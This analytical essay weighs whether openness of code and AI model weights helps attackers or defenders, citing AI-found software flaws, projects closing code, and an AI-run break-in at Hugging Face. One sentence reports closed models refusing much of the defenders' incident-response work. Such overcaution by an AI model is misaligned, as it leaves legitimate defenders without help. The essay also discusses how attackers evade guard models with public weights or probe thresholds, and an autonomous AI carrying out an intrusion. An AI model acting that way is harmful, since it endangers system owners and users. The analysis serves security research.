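In October 2023, Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a public letter timed for an international summit in Britain. Its 1,821 signatories include Yann LeCun (then at Meta), the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier. They accept that people can abuse open models, but point out that people abuse closed technology too, and argue that public scrutiny makes technology "safer, not more dangerous". They offer no measurements and rely on experience with earlier technology,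 so their case depends on how good that record is and how closely AI resembles the earlier technology.

The oldest evidence comes from cryptography. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, explains that since the nineteenth century cryptographers have assumed that an opponent knows the design of their system, and have kept only the key secret. This approach, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is practical because a system's owner can change a leaked key in moments but may take years to replace a leaked design.

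Open security tools are a more recent example. A criminal can use a free program that searches a network for weak points, but so can the network's owner. François and colleagues quote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which reported a general consensus among security experts that publishing such tools does more good than harm. Attackers could often get the tools anyway.

Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming the same of AI research. They argue that the balance depends partly on whether an adequate defence exists and whether other people would have made the same discovery anyway. Programmers can usually repair a software flaw, but there is no way to repair people's tendency to trust a familiar voice.

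### When the advantages cancel out

In 2002, Anderson proved that, under the standard assumptions about how software improves with testing, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. In simplified form, suppose defenders have spent t hours finding and repairing flaws in a large program. An attacker then finds the remaining flaws at a rate of about K / t, where K is a constant for that program. If opening the code makes defenders' searching d times as productive and attackers' searching a times as productive, the rate becomes

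(a / d) · (K / t)

If openness makes both attackers and defenders ten times as productive, the two effects cancel out, because attackers search ten times as fast but the remaining flaws are ten times as hard to find.

As the subtitle of Anderson's paper says, this holds "in an ideal world". In practice, a and d can differ, and searching helps defenders only if four things happen:

1. People examine the system.
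2. They find its faults.
3. Somebody repairs the faults.
4. The repairs reach users.

Attackers need only the first two. If repairs are slow or users don't install them, d falls and openness can help attackers more.

### Looking for faults and finding them

Publishing code does not make anyone read it carefully, though supporters of open software like to say that "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow", a line that Anderson traces to the programmer Eric Raymond. In *Cal.com is going closed source*, Pumfleet mentions a 27-year-old flaw that AI recently found in the core of BSD, an open-source operating system known for its security.

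Outsiders who have an AI model's weights can look for faults that they could not find through an API. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Researchers can record what happens inside such a model as it answers, or test how it behaves after fine-tuning. Google has published Gemma Scope, a set of tools that break down the internal activity of its open Gemma 2 models into simpler patterns that people may be able to interpret. François and colleagues expect such tools to help safety research significantly in the long term.

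An API can also prevent simple measurements. For example, average precision summarises how well a filter works across all possible thresholds, and calculating it requires a score for every item. François and colleagues note that the APIs for Azure and GPT-4 did not supply these scores.

| What an outsider wants to know | With an API | With the weights | With the weights, data and training code |
|---|---|---|---|
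| How the model answers a prompt | Yes, usually with the provider's filters | Yes | Yes |
| What happens inside it as it answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| How it behaves after hostile fine-tuning | Only if the provider allows such tests | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it has changed since the last test | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it saw the test questions in training | Indirect clues | Indirect clues | Yes |
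| Whether different data would have prevented a fault | No | No | Yes, if they can afford to retrain it |

Many faults show up in a model's answers, so outsiders can find them without the weights. For example, evaluators testing GPT-4o, a closed model, noticed that it flattered its users and encouraged self-harm.

If the training data is private, outsiders cannot fully audit a model even when its weights are public. They cannot search the data for patients' records or for documents planted to create a backdoor. If a developer claims to have filtered out hazardous biology, outsiders can test what the model knows but cannot check how much the filter removed. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. The *Deep Ignorance* team could isolate the effect of filtering only because it controlled the training data for every model it compared.

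### Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 partners access through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar tool. Within about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

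The effect soon appeared in public records. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June 2026 as in any month before the Mythos announcement. The organisations include makers of closed software, such as Microsoft and Oracle, and open projects such as Linux. Epoch AI cautions that part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

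Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws they find.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| The models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to the project | 5,087 |
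| The project acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The project released a repair | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, so the models are good at finding real ones. But the projects have fixed only 12% of the flaws reported to them. That figure probably understates their work, because some of the reports are recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and 3,225 of the reports had no independent check before they went to the projects, so some may be false alarms.

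Even so, repair is the bottleneck. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) points out that AI can write repairs as well as find flaws, but also calls the change "a mounting operational challenge" for open projects.

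Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that so few of the flaws had been fixed, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. The company now publishes a hash of each finding, which will let outsiders check later that it has not altered the record. Most of the details remain secret while projects fix the flaws.

Companies seem to repair their own code faster, but this may depend more on having paid staff than on whether the public can read the code. In three weeks, business customers used another of Anthropic's models to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, which is open source, while testing Mythos Preview. In June, several large companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share some of the repair work by backing Akrites, an effort to coordinate repairs to critical open-source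 software (Linux Foundation, 2026).

Delays matter because other people, including criminals, may independently find the same flaws. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's list and found several flaws that projects had apparently fixed before Anthropic reported them. Another company, AISLE, had already found one of them, in the encryption software OpenSSL, and supplied a fix.

### Getting repairs to users

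Closed services have a clear advantage at this step. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, its users did not have to do anything. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, every user would have to download a very large corrected file, and anyone who had fine-tuned the old model would have to repeat that work.

Central updates spread mistakes as quickly as repairs. OpenAI's users received the flattering version in the first place because the company changed the model for them. François and colleagues count protection from unexpected updates among the benefits of openness, since a deployer who holds the weights can test a new version before switching to it.

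There is little evidence on how long people take to adopt a fixed open model or a safer program for loading one. In ordinary software, researchers who find a flaw usually wait about 45 days after a fix before publishing the details. This gives users time to install the fix, but it is not a measure of how long they take. Hugging Face fixed its diffusers library 87 days before Zafran published the flaws. A count of the people still using the old version when the flaws were published would have shown whether the wait was long enough.

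Fixes to open software are usually public. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack people who haven't updated. AI can speed up this comparison, so slow updates become more dangerous as models improve.

### Projects that closed their code

Cal.com, which makes appointment-booking software, closed its main code in April 2026 after five years as open source. Its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet said that now that AI can search code systematically, keeping it open is like giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". The company still publishes a hobbyist version, Cal.diy, but its commercial product handles logins and data differently, so customers can no longer inspect the code that protects their appointments.

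NHS England, which runs the health service in England, also restricted public access to its code. According to HSJ, a health-service magazine, researchers with access to Mythos had warned it about flaws in open-source software used across the NHS. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports that staff had to make all code repositories private by default from 11 May, with public access only in exceptional cases. One of the researchers who found the flaws told HSJ that this "will not improve security".

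*Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) reports that estimates of how many repositories were closed ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850, and that independent researchers had already archived the code. Attackers could therefore still study the old versions, while honest reviewers lost access to new ones.

Three days after the NHS deadline, the Government Digital Service and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which tells departments to keep their code open by default. They accept that source code can save attackers time, and that AI may increase this advantage. They judge that the advantage usually matters less than whether a system has flaws and how quickly its owners can repair them, because attackers can also probe a running service or analyse the finished program. A department may close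 code if publishing it would create a specific and credible route to harm, but must review the decision periodically. This is sensible advice, though the two bodies base it on user research and judgement, not on a measurement of how much time source code saves an attacker.

Kimmich and John add that closing code in response to one powerful model achieves little, because open-weight models reach similar hacking ability within months. This is a good reason to repair flaws quickly but a weaker argument against closing code, since hiding code may become more useful once more attackers have tools to search it.

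Secrecy probably helps most when a program runs only on its owner's servers, as Cal.com's commercial service does, because attackers never get a copy. It helps much less with software that runs on a home user's computer, such as an agent or the program that loads a model, because an attacker can download the same software and analyse it even without the source code.

### Safeguards that can be public

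Kerckhoffs's principle fits some AI safeguards better than others. An attacker who has read all of a sandbox's code still cannot open a blocked folder unless the code has a flaw. Similarly, the method behind a digital signature can be public as long as the private key stays secret.

A guard model has no secret key. Its weights determine which messages it flags, so when they are public, attackers can practise evading it on their own copy without being observed. The operator of a hosted guard can notice repeated failed attempts and block the account.

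It remains unclear how much easier a guard is to evade when its weights are public. Hiding PIGuard's weights would not have stopped the rewritten attacks in the AutoDojo tests, because the attacking model was given only each version's success rate. But the tests included no comparable attackers who had the weights, so they don't show how much the weights would have helped. A direct test would give one team a guard's weights and another only its decisions, with the same time and budget.

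A deployer can use an open guard and keep its threshold private, or retrain it on private examples. The UK guidance similarly tells departments to leave security thresholds and internal network addresses out of public code. Such secrets may slow an attacker, but one who can send enough messages can work out a threshold by trial and error. The home user is better off with protection that works even if the attacker knows about it, such as an agent that cannot send money without her approval.

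### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best recent example for supporters of openness. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. Fortune (2026) reports that the system used several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable refused to do much of the defenders' work.

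Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The Stack reports that this had the added benefit of keeping the attacker's data there. The model helped analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

NVIDIA and more than 100 other organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco, Mozilla and Hugging Face, founded the alliance later that month. They argue that defenders need capable models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Members have contributed tools for several of the four steps. Microsoft's MDASH uses a group of AI agents to find flaws and debate whether those flaws are real, and IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed repairs. NVIDIA published NOOA, software meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace.

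The alliance's founders have commercial reasons to promote open models. NVIDIA, for instance, sells the chips that run them. The alliance's founding statement acknowledges that people can misuse open models and stresses that closed ones carry risks too, but it does not establish which risk is larger. The Linux Foundation, another founding member, is more careful in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). It accepts that developers lose control of published weights and that openness alone does not guarantee trust.

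Closed providers could meet some of the need that the break-in exposed. Anthropic has a programme that lifts certain safeguards for security professionals it has verified, but a defender would have to join before an emergency and send the evidence to Anthropic's servers. One incident also cannot show which side gains more from GLM-5.2, because the model's developer cannot see how many attackers use it.

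### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to time all four steps, and the attackers as well. Counting from the day a flaw enters a system, the number of days that users are exposed is roughly

F + R + U − A

- F is the number of days until a defender finds the flaw.
- R is the number of days the repair then takes.
- U is the number of further days until users install it.
- A is the number of days until an attacker finds the flaw.

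If the result is zero or less, the repair reaches users in time. The table shows three invented cases.

| | Closed system | Open system, slow repair | Open system, quick repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender finds the flaw (F) | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Repair (R) | 14 | 30 | 10 |
| Installation (U) | 2 | 60 | 5 |
| Attacker finds the flaw (A) | 310 | 220 | 220 |
| Days exposed | 6 | 70 | 0 |

In both open systems, defenders find the flaw 100 days sooner than in the closed one. Users benefit only if the repair also reaches them quickly.

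A fair study would compare open and closed systems with similar purposes, budgets and numbers of users. Otherwise its results might only reflect differences in resources, such as Firefox having more staff than a volunteer project. It should also not measure danger by the number of published flaws, because a project that searches harder will publish more.

For AI models, researchers could run a controlled experiment. A developer would plant the same harmless faults in several copies of a model, then randomly assign each team one kind of access: an API, the weights, or the weights and training data. Some teams would try to find and repair the faults, and others would try to exploit them. This would show how much each kind of access helps attackers and defenders, the quantities a and d in Anderson's argument.

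Adoption would be easier to measure. After a major repair, model hubs and software libraries could publish downloads by version, and programs could ask users for permission to report which version they run. Hubs could also count how many derivatives have moved to the corrected model after 30 and 90 days. A is the hardest number to obtain, because attackers rarely announce what they have found. Researchers could estimate it from the first known attack on each flaw, or from how often separate teams of defenders find the same flaw.
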